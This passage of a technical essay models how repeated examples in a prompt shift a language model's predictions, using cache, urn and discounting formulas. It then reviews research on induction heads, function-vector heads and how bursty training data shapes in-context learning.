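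The prediction of a model with a fading prior shifts much further than an urn's, although the model retains far less evidence. Each shot eventually adds −ln γ to the log-odds, or about 0.105 when γ is 0.9. The log-odds also follow a straight line for a learner that compares two fixed hypotheses and gets the same evidence from every shot, so a prompt with only one behaviour may not be enough to distinguish the two models.

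A single counterexample would distinguish the two learners. After 100 shots in the worked example, it would cut the discounting predictor's probability from 0.99997 to 0.90, a drop of more than 8 in log-odds. If the other learner gained 0.105 in log-odds from each shot and lost as much from a counterexample, its prediction would hardly change.

A chatbot that has both a trained tendency and an instruction at the top of the conversation might need a prior with one part that stays fixed and one that fades. The tendency is stored in the weights and is equally available at every position, which favours a fixed prior. The instruction is part of the text and gets further away with every turn, so its influence may fade. Discount factors fitted to transformers' predictions give some idea of how quickly the influence of recent text fades.

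Discounting per word also gives different results from discounting per shot. Clarkson and Robinson's best rate, 0.5% per word, gives a total weight of about 200 words. But if each shot is 50 words long, each new shot multiplies the weight of earlier shots by about 0.78, and the total weight can't exceed about 4.5 shots. With a fixed prior, the ceiling in the worked example would then be 0.32. Under this model, longer shots should lower the ceiling.

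Clarkson and Robinson's own cache follows a simpler curve because they interpolated it with a static model. If the shots follow a long stretch of other text, the behaviour's share of the cache is 1 − γ^n. The probability rises quickly at first, then levels off at the ceiling that λ sets.

### Influence that falls as a power of distance

In the online discussion group, the chance that a word came next fell as a power of the distance since its last use. At long distances, this is a much slower decline than any fixed discount factor gives. Suppose that a shot d places back has a weight of d^(−β), where β is the decay exponent. The total weight of n shots is then

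W = 1 + 2^(−β) + 3^(−β) + … + n^(−β)

When β is below 1, this sum grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−β)/(1 − β). At β = 1 it also grows without limit, but extremely slowly, as ln n. When β is above 1, it converges.

With a fixed prior, the probability is (a + W)/(a + b + W), where W is the total weight. In the worked example, β = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.34 after 10 shots, 0.65 after 100 and 0.86 after 1,000. This β is close to the 0.54 for "theory" in the discussion group. With β = 1, the probability is 0.43 after 1,000 shots and reaches 0.50 after about 10,000. With β = 1.5, W can't exceed about 2.6, so the probability can't exceed 0.215.

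| Predictor (prior 1%) | 1 shot | 10 shots | 20 shots | 100 shots | 1,000 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache with λ = 0.2, initially empty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pólya urn | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.9, fixed prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| γ = 0.9, discounted prior | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5, fixed prior | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
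| β = 1, fixed prior | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| β = 1.5, fixed prior | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The last six predictors make nearly the same prediction after one shot, since all of them give a single fresh observation full weight. Their predictions differ by more than a factor of two at 20 shots and by a factor of nearly five at 100.

For β below 1, the negative log-probability eventually falls as n^(−(1−β)), so its shot exponent is 1 − β. Researchers can measure β and the shot exponent separately. If moving an example further back in a prompt showed that its influence decays with β = 0.3, the negative log-probability should eventually fall with an exponent of 0.7 as shots accumulate. A large mismatch would count against the model. The slope approaches its final value slowly, as it does for the urn. For β = 0.5, it averages −0.40 between 10 and 100 shots and −0.46 between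 100 and 1,000.

Bigelow and colleagues also let evidence grow as a power of the number of shots, but they added it to the log-odds. Here the same power goes into the counts, and therefore into the odds, so the model approaches certainty much more slowly. Two models in which evidence accumulates sublinearly could therefore predict quite different behaviour at 1,000 shots.

If the prior's pseudo-counts sit just before the first shot and lose influence at the same rate as the shots, a hundred shots at β = 0.5 give a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for a prior that doesn't fade. For any β below 1, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for an ordinary urn, because the prior and the early shots fade together. A measured exponent of 1 would therefore not show that the influence of older shots stays constant.

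Under a power law, if every shot is 50 words long, measuring distance in words rather than shots multiplies all the weights by the same constant. This has the same effect as changing the pseudo-counts, and the exponent stays the same. In an exponential model, longer shots change the discount factor itself. Repeating an experiment with longer shots could help to distinguish the two models, as long as the extra words don't make the behaviour clearer.

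All these formulas add up the evidence from each occurrence, apart from any discount. Rosenfeld and Huang doubted that evidence from related words adds up this way, since "loan" isn't three times as likely after three uses of "bank" as after one. They compared averaging the evidence, using only the strongest piece, and summing it with a cap at twice the strongest piece, and found no significant difference in perplexity. Their experiment could not show much about long runs of repeated evidence, but the capped sum would level off after two equally strong shots, well before any of the discounted urns.

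### Shuffling the shots

Rearranging shots that all show the same behaviour changes nothing in any of these models. The order matters only when a prompt is mixed. Suppose that ten shots show the behaviour and ten show its absence, with the same 1% prior as before:

| Predictor | Behaviour in the first ten | Behaviour in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cache with λ = 0.2 that holds all 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
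| Pólya urn | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| γ = 0.9, fixed prior | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| γ = 0.9, discounted prior | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.5, fixed prior | 0.15 | 0.29 |

A Pólya urn and a plain cache large enough to hold every shot ignore order, because they keep only totals. Franchini states that, for the two-outcome urn, texts with the same frequencies give the same next-token probability. Order would matter if the cache had room for only ten shots. It would then give the behaviour a probability of 0.21 when the behaviour came last and 0.008, slightly below the prior, when it came first.

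Exponential and power-law discounting both give more weight to the last ten shots, so finding that recent examples matter more would not show which is right. Moving one example much further back would distinguish them. An example 100 places back has less than a ten-thousandth of the latest example's weight under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, but a tenth under power-law discounting with β = 0.5.

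### When the model's own answers count

So far, someone else has written all the shots. In a conversation, a chatbot's own answers also become part of the recent text, and the same formulas predict what happens next.

An urn model predicts that the probability of the behaviour stays the same on average from one answer to the next. In the worked example, the probability after ten shots is 0.505. It rises to 0.529 if the next answer shows the behaviour and falls to 0.481 if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is still 0.505. Within a single conversation, the probability fluctuates at first and then settles, at a level that differs between conversations.

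As a cache model with a fixed weight λ generates text, the behaviour's probability returns to its static value. Franchini analyses urns in which the probability of the next outcome is a linear function of its share so far, and an interpolated cache that keeps the whole text is an urn of this kind. The average gap between the behaviour's share of the text and its static probability shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − λ), where n is the length of the text. With λ = 0.2, a prompt of 100 shots raises the probability to 0.208, but after the model has written 900 more answers, the average probability is about 0.04.

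The effect of discounting depends on whether the prior fades too. With γ = 0.9 and a fixed prior, the probability after a long run of shots is 0.505, and each answer the model then writes moves it, on average, about 5% of the way back to the 1% prior. If the prior fades too, nothing pulls the probability back. Its average across conversations still doesn't change, but in each conversation it keeps moving until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. After ten shots, when the probability is 0.65, about 65% of conversations would end up showing the behaviour permanently and the rest would lose it.

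Early speech recognisers had a practical version of this problem, because the cache filled with the recogniser's own output unless someone corrected it. Jelinek and colleagues had speakers correct the text before it entered the cache. Clarkson and Robinson replaced some of the earlier words with random ones to imitate recognition errors, and their cache improved on the static model only when at most about 30% of the words were wrong.

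## Is there a cache inside a transformer?

In the 1990s, engineers attached caches to language models as separate programs. A transformer has no separate cache, but its attention heads have almost the same formula as a more selective kind of cache from 2016.

### A cache that compares contexts

A plain cache gives a recent word the same boost at every position, whether or not the word would fit there. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, built a more selective one for a neural network that reads text one word at a time. After each word, such a network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far and determines the next prediction. The neural cache stores each hidden state together with the word that came next. It compares the current state, h_t, with every stored state, h_i, by taking their dot product,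 which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each stored state then votes for the word that followed it:

p_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ h_t · h_i), summed over the earlier positions i that w followed

Similar contexts generally have larger dot products, so they get more weight. If θ h_t · h_i is 4 higher for one stored state than for another, it gets e^4, or about 55, times as much weight. With θ = 0, every position has equal weight and the formula becomes a plain cache. As in the older models, a fixed coefficient λ mixes the cache's prediction with the static one.

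The neural cache needs no training. With a network trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, it cut perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6 when it held 100 words, and to 68.9 when it held 2,000, a 31% reduction. It helped less with a network trained on about fifty times as much text, cutting perplexity on the same test articles from 48.7 to 40.8, or 16%.

In a test on short passages from novels, a cache with a fixed weight improved predictions on one set of passages and worsened them on another. The task was to predict each passage's last word. In the first set, more than 83% of passages already contained that word, and the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In the second, a control set, only 14% did, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Grave and colleagues suggested making the weight depend on the network's hidden state, so that reliance on the cache could vary with context.

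A cache can also help without burstiness. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, stored every hidden state from the text seen so far. They trained a network on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2011, with the sentences in random order. A local cache lowered perplexity only from 268.8 to 265.2, presumably because neighbouring sentences came from unrelated stories. The unlimited cache lowered it to 214.3, apparently more by learning the vocabulary of 2011 news than by following a particular text.

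### From cache to attention head

A transformer's attention heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and takes its dot product with another list, called a key, at every available position. It exponentiates these products and scales them to add up to one, which gives each position's share of attention. The head then outputs the average of a third set of lists, the values, weighted by those shares. This is the same computation as the neural cache if the keys are stored hidden states, the query is the current hidden state, and each value marks the word that came next.

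Attention heads still differ from a neural cache in two ways. Training shapes a head's queries, keys and values, whereas the neural cache uses hidden states as they are. A head's output also feeds into the scores that the model later converts into probabilities, while a cache averages two finished sets of probabilities. The ceiling that a fixed λ imposes therefore doesn't apply to a head, and a large enough contribution from one head could bring a token's probability close to 1.

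If transformers already do what a neural cache does, adding one should not help. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added one to transformers with 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed at 9.17, and the best weight for the cache was at most 0.002. This fits the idea of a built-in cache, but another result complicates it. In a model whose attention reached back only 256 tokens in each layer, a neural cache covering up to 2,048 tokens should have helped, but it lowered perplexity only from 9.65 to 9.63. A copying component trained together with the model lowered it to 9.24. So the neural cache may fail partly because a transformer's final hidden states are poor keys for finding similar contexts.

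The trained copying component also lowered perplexity in the model with full attention, from 9.17 to 9.06, so ordinary transformers don't copy as well as they could. Much of the benefit seems to come from a better training signal. In a smaller model, only about a quarter of the gain remained when the researchers stopped the component from influencing the training of the rest of the network.

### Induction heads

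The neural cache has one convenience that a single attention head lacks, because it stores each context next to the word that followed. A head that searches for earlier uses of the current word finds the word itself, while the useful information is one position further on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers solve this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates the solution with the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C:

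1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of C now carries the information that it follows a B.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for positions that follow a B, and gives most of its attention to C.
3. The induction head raises the score of C as the next token.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same steps promote "sat", then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it works even for pairs that never occurred in training. An induction head resembles the part of IBM's 1991 cache that counted recent word pairs, because it promotes whatever followed the current word earlier, rather than all recent words.

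Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced this improvement. They described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

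Copying also depends on more than a few induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this gain, while a larger group of heads that the researchers identified from the model's weights accounted for nearly all of it. When Godey and Artzi added a copying component to a transformer, only 4 induction heads formed instead of the usual 13 to 15, which suggests that the heads and the component serve the same function. Their ordinary transformer, without this component, was a poor cache over longer distances. When a block of 1,024 random tokens appeared twice, it predicted the second copy worse than a uniform guess, although it had trained on texts twice as long as the block.

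### Heads that carry the task

Suppose a prompt reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". The right continuation, "Lima", hasn't appeared in the prompt, so an induction head that copies exact tokens has nothing useful to copy. Some other heads carry information about the task itself. Researchers can average the output of these heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and add the result to the model's computation on a prompt with no useful examples. The model will then often do the task. Researchers call this average a function vector, and the heads that supply it function-vector heads.

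Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled up to 20% of the heads at a time and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but mostly because some heads score highly as both kinds. When they left the strongest function-vector heads on, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters did no more damage than disabling heads at random.

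Most of the conflict with the 2022 study comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt instead compared predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Improvement over an ordinary text seems to depend more on copying, while performance on a task with new questions depends more on some representation of the task. A questionnaire about a persona is closer to a task with new questions.

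Many-shot prompts contain far more than ten examples, and the balance between function-vector heads and induction heads may change as prompts grow. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) disabled 9% of heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, but the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position. In models that gain layers during training or run some layers repeatedly, losing induction heads eventually did more damage than losing function-vector heads. The models were predicting ordinary text, so these results don't show that induction heads come to matter more than function-vector heads in a long list of questions and answers.

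The boundary between the two kinds is also blurry. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads that attend to the example answers in a prompt, much as induction heads would, but that don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. A researcher who looked only at where such a head attends could easily mistake it for a copying head.

### A repeated anchor in random text

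Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used prompts of random tokens to separate copying from the influence of topic. Each prompt repeated one token, the anchor, several times with a run of random tokens after each occurrence, then ended with the anchor once more. They recorded the probability the model gave each earlier token of coming next, and averaged the results over 5,000 prompts with freshly drawn tokens so that no position could benefit from holding a common word.

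A cache of single words gives all these random tokens nearly the same probability, since each has usually occurred once. All seven models instead gave extra probability to the tokens that had come immediately after an anchor, as a cache of word pairs would. How the size of this boost depended on the anchor's position in the prompt varied between models. For example, it was larger for later occurrences in Mistral and for earlier ones in Falcon-Mamba.

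A second experiment used longer matches. The prompt contained five three-token sequences, spaced 200 random tokens apart. Each sequence had its own first and last tokens, with the shared anchor between them. The prompt ended by repeating the first two tokens of one sequence. A cache of pairs couldn't distinguish between the five endings, because the anchor had preceded all of them. Most of the models usually gave the highest probability to the right ending, though the others often got some extra probability too. This is closer to a cache of triples, or to the neural cache, in which better matches add more probability but weaker matches still add some.

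Bajaj and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the effect by disabling the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores in each of the four transformers. The score measures how much attention a head gives, when a random sequence is repeated, to the token that followed the current one the first time. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, disabling these heads lowered the average probability of the tokens after the anchor more than disabling the same number of random heads. The three exceptions were small, and all involved ten heads or fewer. The clearest case was Llama with 100 heads disabled, where the probability fell by 0.00022, compared with almost no change for random heads. Because these changes are small, the experiment is better evidence about which heads do the copying than about how strongly copying affects ordinary answers.

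Unlike standard transformers, the other three models compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size, and two of them have no attention at all. All three still showed the same preference for whatever had followed the anchor. In Mamba, disabling the 5% of internal channels that contributed most to the effect removed 98% of it, compared with 6% for random channels. Cache-like behaviour therefore doesn't require attention heads, and many kinds of network may learn it when trained to predict text.

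### Sentences that reinforce themselves

If a prompt keeps repeating a sentence, a cache should give each new copy a higher probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, tested this on a transformer with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and measured the average probability of the tokens in each copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than in the first. The average then rose almost without interruption until it levelled off.

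This does not by itself show that the model gives recent text too much weight, because the experiment measures each token after the earlier part of the sentence has already recurred. Given "I love oranges. I love", an ideal predictor would also raise the probability of "oranges". The stronger evidence is that the model repeated whole sentences far more often than people do when it wrote text by always choosing the likeliest token. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues examined, people wrote the same sentence twice in a row only about 0.02% of the time. Each repetition by the model made the next more likely, and it got stuck in a loop. Speech models show something similar. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that the more times researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's output, the more often the model said it over the next 20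 seconds.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. In the smallest LLaMA, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. They then repeated random sentences, keeping two tokens fixed and changing the rest each time. Within several repetitions, the probability of the fixed tokens rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The number of tokens between them made little difference. The simplest kind of induction head can't explain the result for separated tokens, because the token just before the target changed every time. Larger models showed stronger reinforcement, especially for separated tokens.

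A Pólya urn also predicts a probability that rises with every repetition, and learning such a rule would help a model predict ordinary text. Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has already appeared in a Wikipedia passage, the more likely it is to appear again. But the measured curves differ from an urn's in two ways. An urn's probability keeps rising towards 1, whereas the probability in Xu and colleagues' model often levelled off lower. Sentences that were likelier at the start also gained faster and reached higher ceilings, whereas an urn predicts smaller gains for them. If the pseudo-counts total 10, five repetitions raise a token from 1% to 34%, a gain of 33 points, but raise one that starts at 20% to 47%, a gain of only 27 points.

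In principle, an attention head could produce both features. Suppose it gives each matching position e^5, or about 148, times as much attention as any other position. If there are n matches among 1,000 other tokens, the matches' combined share of attention is n/(n + 6.7), which is an urn's formula. The share is 13% for one match and 60% for ten. Each repetition of a ten-token sentence also adds nine tokens that don't match, so the share stays below about 94%. If the head then raises the copied token's score in proportion to this share, tokens that were already more likely can gain more probability. For example, adding 2 to a token's score, and so to its log-odds, raises its probability from 1% to 7%, or from 20% to 65%.

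Real predictions combine many heads, and the ceiling may partly reflect model size. In the 2022 experiment, sentences of random tokens reached much lower probabilities than natural sentences, but in the later experiment their probabilities came close to 1 after ten repetitions. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and much more training text explain the difference.

*When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured a repeated word's probability one clause after the repetitions had ended. In all 13 models, additional copies first raised the probability and then lowered it, which no urn can do. The probability may fall because a long repetition followed by something new is itself a pattern, and a text that has just stopped repeating a word is unlikely to resume immediately. Training a model to follow instructions made the fall larger.

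### Repetition in long texts

A strong tendency to copy might make a model's own writing repetitive. For each of four GPT models, *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared 100 long stories by the model with 100 books of matching length by human authors. The average story length ranged from about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 600,000 for GPT-5. Tanaka-Ishii counted repeated blocks of characters. In "banana", the two-letter blocks are "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na", so two of the five are repeats. Tanaka-Ishii used these counts to estimate how quickly the variety of blocks grows as the blocks get longer. Slower growth means that a text reuses more of its earlier material.

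The human books had about the same average growth rate at every length. The GPT models' rate rose with model size, and the rates for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 were well above the human average. The larger models therefore seem to reuse earlier wording less than novelists do, which is the opposite of what an overactive cache would produce. The earlier GPT models produced unusually long exact repetitions, but GPT-5's longest repeats were about as long as those in human books.

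The study tested only one company's models, and almost all the texts were fiction. It also doesn't identify a mechanism. Later training, or the way the software picks each token, could be suppressing repetition that the attention heads would otherwise promote.

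## Does bursty training text produce in-context learning?

Induction heads form while a transformer learns to predict text, so looking back for earlier uses of a word must improve the model's predictions. Burstiness could explain why, because earlier uses are a better guide to what comes next if words cluster.

The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters, which let them control exactly how often each character recurred.

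### Copying a label or remembering it

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels, which researchers call in-weights learning. If the same character appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could instead copy its label from there.

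Chan and colleagues varied burstiness by changing the proportions of two kinds of sequence. In bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were drawn at random, so the final one had seldom appeared before. Copying therefore worked reliably only in the bursty sequences. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that burstiness alone doesn't guarantee in-context learning, and that contrast within a context, like that between the two repeated characters, is what separates in-context learning from indiscriminate label copying.

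They used two tests to find out which method a model had learned:

- For in-context learning, they took two characters that the model had never seen, showed four examples of each, and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1. The model then had to label another example. They compared only its scores for 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. A plain cache of labels would do no better, since each label had occurred four times.
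- For in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the final character hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence. Guessing would usually be right once in 1,600 attempts.

Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the first test and worse on the second. With the share fixed at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters. It also improved when each character had several possible labels or more varied drawings, both of which made memorising harder.

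In ordinary language, a few words are very common and most are rare. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the word with rank r is proportional to 1/r^z, with z close to 1. When all 12,800 characters were equally common (z = 0), the model learned from context but memorised almost nothing. At z = 1, it memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. It did not memorise the rarer characters at any value of z. At z = 1, the model was also less likely to output a label from the context, but the test didn't detect this because it compared only the two labels shown.

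Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. They tried 15 training settings for each of two recurrent designs at two depths, and none of the networks beat chance on the in-context test. This doesn't seem to be a general limitation of recurrent networks. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) found in *Is attention required for ICL?* that all thirteen designs they tested, including recurrent networks, could learn from context on simpler tasks, such as recalling which number had followed a letter, though the recurrent networks' best results depended on a few lucky settings.

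### Exact copies

Burstiness alone didn't produce in-context learning on more complicated data. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, again made 90% of the training sequences bursty, but used three collections of natural images. The models didn't learn from context until the three related images in each bursty sequence were exact copies of the final image.

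Recordings of brain activity were harder still. Bratulić and colleagues tested models on three unfamiliar sets of recordings, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Burstiness alone gave 33% to 34% accuracy. Adding exact copies, and swapping some labels to make memorising harder, raised accuracy to 38%, 40% and 48%.

Their explanation is that induction heads and previous-token heads are of little use without each other. Exact copies make matches easy to find, so even a partly formed previous-token head gives the model some benefit.

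On the handwritten characters, a single exact copy in the context was enough to produce in-context learning, and Bratulić and colleagues concluded that burstiness isn't essential. That conclusion depends on how burstiness is defined. With 1,600 equally common characters, a given one would appear among eight random images in about one of every 200 sequences. A character that appears among the eight in every sequence that ends with it is still extremely bursty by Church's measure. The result does show that a model can learn to copy without seeing long runs of repeats.

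Repeated words are easier to match than photographs, because the second "Zebedee" in a letter normally consists of the same tokens as the first. Two answers from the same persona may share few words, so learning to recognise that they belong together may be more like learning to match photographs.

### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on a billion tokens of web text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. No induction heads formed when the share was 30%. Higher shares produced stronger induction heads, but the heads didn't appear any earlier.

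The researchers then replaced the single idea of burstiness with two quantities. Suppose "Zebedee has" occurs in a text and "Zebedee" later appears again.

- Frequency is the share of all tokens that are repeats of this kind, where an earlier continuation is available to copy.
- Reliability is how often the same continuation, here "has", follows the repeat.

The researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real web text and trained 60 models on it, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Each model had two layers and about 50 million parameters, and trained on 64-token sequences. They scored each model by the highest induction score among its heads.

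At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. They never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however frequent the repeats. The total number of repeated pairs therefore doesn't by itself determine whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination produced induction heads.

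The curve that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the results puts the boundary, where the score is about one half, at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

By this formula, the required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.9. Halving reliability has about the same effect as dividing frequency by six. Weaker heads can form somewhat below these values.

A third experiment used fully artificial languages to test the role of Zipf's law. The distribution of word frequencies mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in a language that followed Zipf's law, had word categories and made each word depend on the one before. With much more repetition, they also formed when all words were equally frequent. Rare words therefore seem less essential here than rare characters were in the image experiments,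 perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A model can have induction heads that copy continuations without relying mainly on them to answer every question.

### Longer contexts and competition with memory

Aoyama and colleagues also found a simple formula for when induction heads appear. If each update of the weights uses B sequences of C tokens, the number of updates needed is about

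e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the sequence length reduces the number of updates by about 35%, although the model reads about 30% more text in total. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that longer contexts slow learning. They trained small transformers on a task that depended on one relevant token among T tokens, and repeated the relevant token R times. Performance hardly improved at first, then rose suddenly. The length of the initial plateau was proportional to (T/R)^0.80, so doubling the context lengthened it by about 74%, but doubling both the context and the number of repeats left it unchanged.

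The two results are compatible. In natural text, a longer passage usually contains more repeated pairs, and each update also covers more tokens. Zucchet and colleagues could lengthen the context without adding repeats, which only made the relevant token harder to find. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context. They suggest that burstiness might help by bringing related items closer together, in effect shortening the context, but they didn't test this.

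A later theorem also covers the competition between copying and memorising. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a transformer can complete a pair either from memory or by finding the pair earlier in the context. Once it has memorised the usual pairs, the training signal that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

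r + (1 − r)v

of its original strength, where r is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If r is 10% and v is 5%, only about 15% of the signal remains. The rest of the time, the model already knows the answer and has nothing to gain from copying. If each relevant pair occurs b times in the context, the signal is about b times as strong, provided that the context contains many more irrelevant pairs.

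The proof assumes a simplified transformer and idealised data, but it explains much of what Chan and colleagues saw. Rare characters raise r, changing labels raise v, and bursty sequences raise b.

### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), most runs continued for up to 50 million. Although the training sequences were bursty throughout, in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, while predictions on those sequences kept improving. The model had slowly switched to recalling memorized labels, even though copying the label from the context would still have given the right answer every time.

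Singh and colleagues suggest that models end up relying on memorised labels rather than context because attention never matches perfectly. A head always gives some attention to the wrong items, so its answer is slightly less than certain, while a memorised label can get closer to certainty. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a related account, in which using context is more accurate while the model has seen few examples of a class, and memory becomes more accurate once it has seen enough.

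Making the transformer deeper didn't prevent the fading. More characters, a wider network or a Zipf exponent of 1 slowed or delayed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it over the period tested, but left the model with little or no memorised knowledge. Fading also occurred when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with a language model's numerical representations of tokens, grouped into 3,200 classes of five.

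It is less clear that fading affects models trained on ordinary text. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found fading consistently when training included a moderate variety of tasks. Models trained on little variety memorised immediately, while those trained on a lot often kept their ability to generalise. Language has an enormous number of rare words and word combinations, so a model is unlikely to memorise so much that context no longer improves its predictions.

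Exact repeats also help in-context learning last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persisted when the final item matched an earlier one exactly, and Bratulić and colleagues found that it faded less with exact copies. Both results fit the explanation based on imperfect matching and suggest that copying words should last longer than matching merely similar items.

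### A test on real documents

Developers usually train language models on sequences of fixed length, each made by joining several documents that may be unrelated. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, varied burstiness by changing how the documents were joined. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, but joined the documents at random, by source (such as Wikipedia or computer code) or by similarity. In a fourth version, the model couldn't attend from one document to another.

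The measure of burstiness is a coefficient for how steeply token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest within a sequence. A lower coefficient means burstier text. In-context accuracy is the average over seven text-classification tasks. Prompts contained 20 examples for models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and 48 for those trained on sequences of 8,192.

| How documents were joined | Coefficient (2,048 tokens) | Accuracy | Coefficient (8,192 tokens) | Accuracy |
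|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.122 | 63.5% | 1.976 | 62.4% |
| Same source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 1.951 | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% | 1.925 | 69.5% |
| No attention between documents | 2.119 | 70.5% | 1.952 | 71.2% |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises with burstiness. But blocking attention between documents gave accuracy more than five points higher than joining documents from the same source, even though the coefficient was almost the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspect that similar documents help by reducing distraction, and that burstiness may only be a sign of reduced distraction.

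The near-identical values suggest that the coefficient describes the whole sequence, but the fourth model could see only one document at a time, and a single document may well be burstier than several joined together. This makes the comparison less exact, but burstiness alone still seems unlikely to explain the improvement in the first three rows.

### Whether the curve follows the text

Bursty training text can explain why a model learns to copy from context. But the model's adaptation curve, which is how much each further occurrence of a word raises that word's probability, may not have the same shape as the bursts in the training text.

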